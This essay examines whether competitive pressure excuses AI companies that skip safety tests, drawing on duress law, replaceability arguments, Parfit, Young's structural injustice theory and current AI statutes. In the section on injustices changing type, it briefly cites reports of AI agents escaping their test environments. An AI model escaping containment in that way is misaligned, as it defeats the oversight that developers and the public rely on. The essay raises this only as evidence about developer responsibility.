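A criminal court has to convict or acquit, though pressure that fails as a defence may still shorten the sentence. Gardner points out that outside the law, justifications and excuses come in degrees. Competitive pressure could therefore reduce a company's blame without removing it.

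### What the law asks of people under threat

Criminal lawyers have long had to decide when pressure excuses a crime. Duress is a defence for someone who commits a crime because of a threat, and necessity for someone who commits one to prevent a greater harm. Duress is usually an excuse, but necessity is harder to classify. In Gardner's example, a fire engine runs a red light in an emergency and crashes, and the driver may have acted rightly or only understandably. The conditions that these defences impose can be informative about AI companies even outside a criminal trial.

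The threat has to be serious. New York's *Section 40.00 Duress* requires a threat of unlawful physical force that "a person of reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. The *Rome Statute*, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm, and the defendant must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing and eating a cabin boy, although they were starving. Losing customers is a much smaller threat than any of these.

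On the other hand, skipping a test is usually a much smaller wrong than murder, so a smaller threat might excuse it. That depends on what the test was for. If skipping it adds a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people, that is 100 expected deaths, which protecting a company's market share can't justify. If it only means that a chatbot will give some wrong train times, a company near bankruptcy has a fair excuse.

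The pressure on an AI company to drop its tests comes from rivals selling their products, not from anyone threatening to ruin it. Whether this difference matters is disputed in law. The encyclopedia article *Excuse* describes a driver who can save his own life only by running over a drunk man on the road. He may have a defence of duress if an escaping prisoner would otherwise kill him, but almost certainly not if he would otherwise fall into an abyss. A companion article, also called *Excuse*, finds it difficult to distinguish such cases in principle, and German law excuses people in both. The German approach seems fairer, since the driver is equally trapped either way. So a company should not lose its excuse merely because the danger it faces comes from a market.

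The person under threat must also have had no reasonable way out. In Massachusetts, according to *Instruction 9.230 Duress* (2017), the defence fails if the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to escape. A leading AI company can usually release a less capable model, tell its customers why the better one is late, or wait a few weeks, as some companies did in 2026. These options cost money but can still be reasonable. A start-up with cash for one more month has fewer options, though it could still sell itself or close.

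Companies would probably find it hardest to show that they had no part in creating the danger. New York and Massachusetts both deny the defence of duress to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where they were likely to be threatened. Similarly, under international law, states cannot plead necessity if they contributed to the situation. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning about advanced AI before they began to build it, and they knew that others were building it too. It may be unfair to call them reckless if they hoped to make the technology safer, but they can't say that the competition took them by surprise. A translation agency that adopts AI because its competitors have done so has a much better claim, since it was already in business when the competition to use AI reached its industry.

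The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia judged a far more terrible case, that of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who took part in the massacre of prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995. He said that when he objected, his superiors told him he could line up with the victims. The majority of the appeal judges allowed duress to reduce his sentence but not to acquit him. Judge Antonio Cassese dissented, as Lubaale (2025) recounts in *The Defence of Duress*. He thought duress could, under certain conditions, be a complete defence even to killing innocent people. One factor he considered was whether others would have killed the victims anyway.

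### "If I don't do it, somebody else will"

People who face no threat also argue that if they don't do something, someone else will. In July 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, defended arms exports by saying that if Britain closed its defence industry, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". This is the replaceability argument. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* spells out its logic: if the harm will happen whatever I do, there is no point in criticising me for doing it.

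The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which also appeared in Polish (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because another scientist would otherwise take it. Glover saw that this reasoning would excuse a great deal, even working as a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do it. He also thought that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, as he did, would find it very hard to refute.

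Glover first distinguished acts that make no difference from acts that make a very small one. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The bandits then have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit believes he has harmed nobody. But the villagers have still lost all 10,000 beans, and every bandit has eaten a whole lunch. Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, we should count each contribution as a fraction of the total, not as zero. An AI company that adds an imperceptible amount to the risk facing each of eight billion people is in the same position as the bandits.

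The scientist's case is different, because the weapons programme would be just as large without him. Glover rejected the common response of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Asking what would happen if every scientist developed chemical weapons leaves out the fact that someone else is ready to take this scientist's place. Once the question includes that fact, the answer is again that refusing changes nothing.

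An appeal to fairness did not persuade him either. If one person stops pushing a broken-down car, the others have to push harder, but nobody has to work harder because a neighbour didn't vote. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, points out that this argument assumes unfairness is wrong only when it burdens somebody. A critic could say that leaving the work to others is wrong in itself.

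Glover's own answer was to look for side effects. The scientist could do something useful elsewhere, whereas his replacement might not. Refusing on principle could make such work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, the dishonesty may spread to the rest of his life. One person's act can also set off what Glover called a spiral, as when a few people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it, and more people sell. A new AI company may start such a spiral if its arrival persuades investors to fund its rivals.

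These side effects often defeat the replaceability argument, but not always. Glover thought we should accept it, for example, if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed, and has little hope of other work, though his English abstract adds that "the fact sometimes should not be publicized".

Many people in AI are less replaceable than this scientist. Drago observes that few people can push the technology forward, and says that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and had to add a reported 500 million. A company would not pay so much for someone easy to replace. Mechanize's claim that automation is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with its efforts to recruit engineers. The company evidently thinks engineers affect when full automation comes, even if they may not affect whether it comes.

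### Williams and Parfit

Bernard Williams had already described a chemist much like Glover's in 1973. George is in poor health, has small children, and cannot find work. He is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the research harder. Someone who looks only at results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice was an attack on George's integrity, the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions, because it counts those convictions as just one more inconvenience to weigh.

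In Williams's other example, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 captives. The soldiers' captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots the twentieth. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but that it was wrong to find this obvious. A person's own actions matter, as well as the outcome.

Glover replied that strong revulsion can be mistaken, just as an atheist may feel guilty about missing church without having any reason to go. He would admire a man who could not bring himself to fire, but would be less impressed by one who explained that he was preserving his integrity when shooting would have saved 19 lives. This reply is convincing about Jim, who can see exactly whom he would save, but less convincing about George, who has only a prediction about how hard a stranger will work. Integrity also gives an engineer a better reason to leave an AI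 company than it gives us to blame one who stays, since people with different convictions can both act with integrity.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that excused them, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

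Suppose that three AI companies are racing, and that a disaster will follow if at least two of them continue. None can prevent it by stopping alone, because the other two would go on. Each can therefore say truthfully that the disaster would have happened without it. But this excuses none of them, because together they are causing the disaster, and each of them knows this.

Parfit's answer is less helpful in the case of Glover's scientist. The scientist's replacement has not done anything yet, so no group has caused the harm together. Parfit's examples show that companies can share the blame for a race, but not that a company must stop when it is sure the others won't.

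### "Better us than others"

Blair said that British restraint would make no difference. AI companies often go further and claim that a careful developer's presence makes things better. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about how its AI models should behave, Anthropic calls its decision to build a dangerous technology a "calculated bet". It would rather have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than leave that position to developers who care less about safety. If this claim is true, it justifies the decision, and Anthropic has nothing to excuse.

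The argument succeeds only if a careful newcomer lowers risk more by finding safer methods that others copy than it raises risk by making everybody hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that existing developers alone create a 10 percent risk of disaster. The newcomer's safer methods lower this by 2 percentage points, but its competition raises it by 3. The risk is then 10 − 2 + 3 = 11 percent, so the newcomer has made matters worse despite being the most careful company in the market. If its competition added only 1 point, the risk would fall to 9 percent.

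Nobody has measured either effect, so a company that uses the argument has to estimate both itself, along with the 10 percent, and it has a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic makes its bet on the condition that "powerful AI is coming regardless", but how soon it comes, and from whom, depends partly on companies like Anthropic.

Honest estimates could also lead to a bad result. Suppose that ten groups are thinking of founding a careful AI company, and that any of them would raise the risk by 1 point. Their estimates are right on average, but vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each group then has about a 31 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would reduce the risk. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group makes this mistake and goes ahead is 1 − 0.69¹⁰, or more than 97 percent. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member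 tends to decide for everybody, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

This is a good reason to want somebody else to check the estimate. American criminal law has such a check in the Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many states have drawn on. According to the textbook *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the Code can justify a crime that prevents a greater harm, but a judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was greater.

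Crooked Timber's *Consequentialism, compassion and confidence* (2009) offers a more general reason for caution. It argues that people are too confident in predicting the long-term consequences of their actions and would do better to follow rules with good general effects. But a rule against ever working on dangerous technology would keep out the people most worried about it, and might leave the work to people who aren't worried. A more sensible rule would let a company enter the field if outsiders with nothing to gain had examined its reasons and found them convincing.

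### Holding back alone

A company that entered the market for bad reasons may still have good reasons to stay. Suppose the newcomer in the example realises its mistake and considers closing. Closing would remove the 2 points of safety it contributed, but only 1 of the 3 points of risk it added through competition, because its rivals have already hired more staff and learned its methods. The risk would rise from 11 to 12 percent. Staying is then the better choice, though that doesn't make the decision to enter any better.

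The strongest defence of a company that gives way is that holding back alone may hurt it badly and achieve nothing, or even do harm. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withdrawing its promise to pause and, according to Fudan University, repeated in June 2026 that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one. The fear of losing the lead to China is one obstacle to a slowdown, and the stock market is another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the market depends on optimism about AI, so the costs of a slowdown would reach far beyond the companies themselves. Even Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who compares rapid AI progress to a runaway nuclear reaction, said that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", which is different from asking OpenAI to stop alone.

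This is a good defence for a company that has told the truth about its situation and looked hard for alternatives, but it assumes that rivals will not respond. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which Anthropic announces an indefinite pause, partly to put as much pressure as possible on other companies. It shares its evidence with them and with outside evaluators, who issue their own statements. The expense of such a pause might make it persuasive, since a company would be unlikely to give up its lead because of a danger it had invented.

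Suppose that a company's pause raises the risk by 1 point if the other companies do not follow, but lowers it by 4 points if they do. If q is the probability that they follow, a pause reduces the expected risk when 4q is greater than 1 − q, or when q is above 20 percent. A company that is almost certain nobody will follow can reasonably carry on. But a company that thinks the chance is one in three cannot say that restraint would change nothing, and if it carries on, it does so because it is unwilling to accept the losses that pausing might bring.

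### What a company still owes

A company with a good defence for staying in the race still has duties, because some things it could do would help and would hardly set it back, whatever its rivals do.

A company that drops a test because of competition should say so and name the test, the danger, and the competitor it is worried about, unless publishing the details would help someone cause harm. Glover's suggestion that people should sometimes keep quiet about replaceability is especially bad advice here, because the public bears much of the risk and nobody can correct the company's estimates if it doesn't disclose them.

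A company that blames competitive pressure should also support binding rules. It says it would hold back if its competitors did, and a law could make them do so. If it lobbies against such a law, we have reason to doubt that competition was what stopped it from holding back. It can still oppose a badly written bill, but it should say what it would accept instead.

By this standard, some companies have done fairly well. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic might profit from such rules, but they could still be useful. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' letter about slowing the automation of AI research. But endorsing a letter is easy, and a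 company shows more commitment by supporting a specific law that would delay its own products.

Laws take time, and Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. In the meantime, a company can at least avoid making the race worse. Without losing its position, it can decline to release a model early just to spoil a rival's launch and avoid exaggerating how close its competitors are.

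In an essay about the United States and China, Anthropic writes that democracies "must lead" in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma and so is helping to create the danger he wants to avoid. In a security dilemma, one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke it to respond. Anthropic could answer that a longer lead would give American companies more time for safety work, but that argument is reasonable only if they use the lead to slow down. If they use it to get further ahead, they increase the pressure on China and cannot fairly cite China's response as their excuse.

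Finally, a company may have to pay for harm that it was justified in risking. In 1905 a steamship captain kept his ship tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, and the ship battered the dock. The state's supreme court agreed in 1910 that he had been right not to cast off, but made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage because the captain had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Similarly, an AI company that stays in the race for good reasons should not expect the people it injures to bear the cost.

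## Who answers for the rules under which firms and states compete?

A company that pays for the damage it does has taken responsibility for its own conduct, but the conditions under which it and its rivals compete stay the same. Many people create those conditions. Legislators decide which tests to require, investors decide how long a company can go without profits, and each developer's launches put pressure on the others. If the race ends badly, all of them will have contributed, and each will be able to blame someone else.

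### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

The Uber crash of 2018 posed the same problem. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake, the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone, and managers had recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one. Arizona had welcomed the tests and barely supervised them. Federal investigators criticised the driver, the company and the state. But prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and only the driver was convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

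In such cases, Thompson asked whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly. By that test the driver, the engineers and the managers all bear some responsibility, and the involvement of others doesn't reduce it. He rejected two common approaches. One holds the person at the top responsible for everything that happens below. The other holds the organisation responsible as a whole, which can mean that no particular person is held responsible.

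Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the phrase "many hands" can cover. Responsibility is fragmented if different people are responsible for different features of an outcome, as in the Uber crash. There is a responsibility void if several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. A void would arise, for example, if three companies each released a carefully tested AI agent and the agents caused a market crash through an interaction that nobody could have foreseen.

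Responsibility for how AI developers compete seems mostly to be divided among several people. One person skips a test, another funds the company that skipped it, and a third votes against requiring the test. Even if each of them has a decent excuse, someone still has to change the conditions that led to the decision, and looking for culprits may not identify that person.

### Young's two models

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a theory for this problem. Her main example in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) is clothing made in sweatshops. The American department store J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among factories and people sewing at home. Firms at the bottom of such chains were often barely solvent. An owner who paid too little could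 say, perhaps correctly, that a cheaper factory would otherwise take the order.

Young called the usual search for a wrongdoer the liability model. She wanted to keep it for owners who broke labour laws and managers who hired thugs to beat workers. But people who use this model assume that normal conditions are acceptable and look for a departure from them, such as a robbery or an oil spill. In the clothing trade, much of the harm came from normal conditions. Shoppers wanted low prices, poor countries competed for factories, and most people in the supply chain followed accepted rules.

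Under her alternative, the social connection model, everyone who takes part in an unjust process has a duty to help change it. The duty is mainly forward-looking and does not imply guilt. People share it and can fulfil it only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott will not improve a factory.

Young kept this duty separate from blame for two reasons. First, a particular worker's suffering usually cannot be traced to a particular purchase. Second, people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to blame, which is easy when others are also involved.

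The first reason is weaker for AI. Disney alone licensed products made in more than 30,000 factories, whereas a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and they keep records of what they tested and released. Investigators can often trace a harmful decision to a company, and sometimes to a particular meeting. Young's model is more useful for people further from the decision, such as investors, legislators and customers, who help make it likely but do not take it.

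### Duties without blame

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's posthumous book on the subject, objected to separating the duty from blame. She argued that someone who has a duty to act and fails to do so should be open to blame. Otherwise they can neglect the duty for as long as they like, because under Young's model they are only ever responsible for the next task.

Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli make a similar objection in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They ask what Young would say in twenty years about people who could have helped and did nothing. If she would not hold their past inaction against them, they have little incentive to act now. If she would blame them, her model is much closer to the liability model than she claimed.

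They also think a purely forward-looking model is unfair. Suppose one AI company spends heavily on safety research while its rival spends the money on chips. Years later, a regulator asks both for experts to help write safety standards. The rival replies that it has hardly any and that the careful company should do the work. If only present ability counts, the rival is excused from helping because it neglected its earlier duty to invest in safety.

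Young's theory can survive the objection if it is amended so that a party with a forward-looking duty can be blamed for missing a deadline. A company might have until June to publish its test results, and a legislature until the end of its session to vote on a bill. For most injustices it would be enough to assign blame afterwards, but some of the harms people fear from AI are irreversible, so the deadlines have to come early enough that someone can still act after a party misses one.

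Barry and Ferracioli also dispute that holding one person more responsible makes others less responsible. If a factory owner keeps a dangerous workshop because her customers demand impossibly low prices, both she and the customers can be liable.

### Pure, avoidable or deliberate?

Young illustrated structural injustice with the story of Sandy, a single mother who is close to homelessness although no one has obviously wronged her. In her chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), the political theorist Maeve McKeown doubts that such cases are as blameless as they look, arguing that powerful people have more "elbow room" than Young allowed. Landlords could charge less, and governments could pay for legal help. When a programme in the South Bronx provided lawyers for families facing eviction between 2005 and 2008, it prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases.

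McKeown therefore divides structural injustice into three types:

| Type | Could people foresee it? | Could anyone remedy it? | Does anyone want it to continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No, short of changing the whole system | No |
| Avoidable | Yes | Yes, but they fail to | Not necessarily |
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes, but they keep it going | Yes, because they benefit |

McKeown counts Sandy's situation as avoidable. She considers sweatshops deliberate, because multinational companies profit from cheap labour and lobby to keep it cheap. She doubts that any injustice is pure. Climate change is her best candidate, but it fits badly because scientists foresaw it decades ago. Unlike Young, she holds powerful people morally responsible for both avoidable and deliberate injustice.

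Developers and investors collect the profits of the AI race, while billions of people who never agreed to the risk would share the losses. Readers can dispute whether a risk of future harm is already an injustice, but this distribution is close enough to Young's idea to make the classification useful.

The AI race is not pure. The people running it have described the danger, and more than a thousand AI company employees signed the letter about it in July. Several governments and companies could reduce the danger, though perhaps none could remove it alone, since an American law would not bind Chinese developers. If two neighbours could lift a fallen tree off the road together, neither is excused because it is too heavy for one, but either is excused if he asked for help and the other refused. So the race is avoidable, and the fairest complaint against any one participant is that it has not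 seriously tried to organise a joint remedy.

Parts of the race may be deliberate. Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political campaign group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law on advanced AI. But the group says it wants a single national law instead of different rules in every state, and Brockman himself has since proposed shared limits on AI. The campaign is good evidence that its backers opposed a particular law, but weaker evidence that they want the public to remain in danger. Unlike a clothing company, which profits directly from low wages, an AI company would not profit from a catastrophe.

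An injustice can also change type. Jude Browne, McKeown's co-editor, writes of a transition from structural injustices to ones in which somebody is at fault. CFC manufacturers could not have known in 1950 that they were damaging the ozone layer, but by the late 1980s they could no longer plead ignorance. Each published report of an AI agent escaping from its test environment similarly makes it harder for AI developers to plead ignorance.

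### Does a structural view dissolve responsibility?

The structural view of AI risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in 2019 also covers harm that involves neither an accident nor misuse. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to find missile submarines, a government that feared losing its submarines might strike first in a crisis. The software would have made war more likely even though it worked as intended and nobody misused it.

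In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that the word "structural" sounds to him as if "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong". He wrote that "accident" can still suggest blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them.

Shah may well be right about how the word sounds, but a structural explanation gives us more people to question, because a longer chain of causes contains more decisions. In the submarine case, somebody commissioned the software, somebody deployed it, and two governments could have discussed it before the crisis. We lose track of who is responsible only if we stop at "incentives" and don't ask who created them and who could change them.

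Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask who could change the rules under which firms and states compete, but they say little about what a legislature owes if it knows about the danger and does nothing. McKeown's category of avoidable injustice helps with that question.

### Dividing the work

Young knew that nobody can work on every injustice at once. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, a report of a talk she gave, describes four measures for deciding where to put one's energy: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. A review of her book *Responsibility for Justice* explains power as how much influence someone has over the process behind the injustice, and privilege as how much they gain from it and therefore how easily they could bear a change. Interest is their stake in ending the injustice, and collective ability is how well they can join with others to act.

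Young died in 2006 and did not apply these measures to AI. The table is one way of doing so.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in changing the rules | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | High: chooses what to train and release, and sets the pace for rivals | High: earns the revenue | Mixed: fears a careless rival but also wants to win | High in principle, because there are few companies; competition law may limit agreements |
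| Large investor | High before investing, usually lower afterwards | High: can often afford to wait for returns | Mixed: wants growth, but a disaster would hit its other investments | Moderate: can agree conditions with other investors |
| National government | Very high at home if it hosts developers, limited abroad | Varies: tax revenue and military advantage | High, though elections reward quick results | High at home; depends on rivals abroad |
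| Employee | Usually low alone, higher for scarce specialists | High pay, often in shares | Mixed: shares the danger but may lose income | High if many act together |

The measures suggest different tasks for governments and developers. A government that hosts developers should write rules, enforce them and seek similar rules abroad. Developers should share evidence of danger and, if competition law prevents them from agreeing on a delay, ask the government for permission. The measures do not give each party a percentage of responsibility, because Young offered no way to add power to interest.

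An investor has most influence before it commits its money, when it can insist on outside testing. An investor with stakes in several rivals has a further reason to require testing from all of them, because it gains little when one takes customers from another. An employee can refuse a task, report a broken promise or persuade colleagues to object together. A junior engineer who does none of this is less responsible than a minister who ignores a warning.

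Young also assigned duties to victims of injustice, because they have the strongest interest in change and often know most about the harm. That sounds harsh when the victims have little power. A translator who has lost work to AI may have useful evidence for a legislator, but it would be absurd to expect as much of her as of the company that sells the software.

The measures apply only to people who already have a duty. Gunnemyr (2020) explains in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that Young uses participation to determine who has a duty and the four measures to guide how those people act on it. Gunnemyr argues in his subtitle that participation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for political responsibility. AI gives some support to the claim that participation isn't necessary. A country with no AI industry could still be a good host for negotiations between the United States and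 China, and it would be strange if its government had no reason to offer just because it had stayed out of the race.

### Laws that bind developers one by one

Legislators can set a threshold and place duties on every company above it, whatever its competitors do. They can do this before everyone has accepted their share of responsibility.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times as high and place their main duties on companies that train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, generally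 within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

| Law | Training threshold | Maximum fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025 for new models; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
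| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

A company cannot escape these duties by showing that its rivals neglect theirs. The European law also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. Young likewise wanted states to enforce labour standards so that decent employers need not fear being undercut.

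A fine of three percent of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue, while a company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. The American fines alone will therefore hardly affect such a company's decisions. Bad publicity may affect them more, and the European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

Another weakness of the state laws is that each company writes its own safety framework. Anthropic, for example, could follow its policy faithfully and still speed up because of a careless rival. The duties to publish and report apply regardless of what competitors do, but the company's promise to be careful may depend on their behavior. The European law goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks, though regulators and courts will have to decide how much is enough.

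The state laws may not last either, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. None of the three laws puts comparable duties on the investors who finance the race or the governments that decline to regulate it. Voters have to hold those governments to account, which they can do only if they know which officials blocked which rules.

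### Blaming a few executives

A focus on individuals can also go too far. Young observed that campaigners against sweatshops rarely asked for a factory to close, because for every one that shut, two more were likely to open elsewhere. Replacing the head of an AI company may achieve as little as closing one factory.

Events at OpenAI in November 2023 show how much an executive's position depends on other people. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. McKeown uses an idea from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg that fits this case. A teacher's grades give her power over students only because parents, universities and employers act on them. Similarly, the board could take away Altman's title but could not make employees and investors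 stop treating him as the leader.

The episode does not prove that executives are interchangeable. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose as OpenAI's interim CEO, had said two months earlier that AI development should slow to a tenth to a fifth of its speed at the time. We don't know what he would have done with more time, but employees and investors evidently thought it mattered who was in charge.

Blaming a particular company can also help to change the rules. Barry and Ferracioli argue that campaigners against sweatshops succeeded partly because accusing well-known brands such as Nike gave shoppers a reason to care. In 1998 Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, admitted that the public associated its products with "slave wages", and promised to raise the minimum age of workers and improve the air in its factories.

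But other companies kept buying from dangerous factories. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for Western brands. Police arrested the building's owner within days. He may well have deserved it, but thousands of other factories were still competing on price. The next month, clothing companies and trade unions signed a binding agreement that eventually covered about 1,600 factories and more than 200 brands. Independent engineers inspected the buildings. Brands had to make sure that suppliers could afford repairs, and had to stop buying from any supplier that refused to make them. Walmart and Gap declined to join and helped set up a separate scheme.

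According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, collective rules for AI need a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to set limits, the technical means to monitor compliance and the political means to punish violations. The Bangladesh agreement had a version of all four. AI companies and governments have begun to agree on how to define the problem, but the American government and Anthropic, for example, remain far apart on where to set limits.
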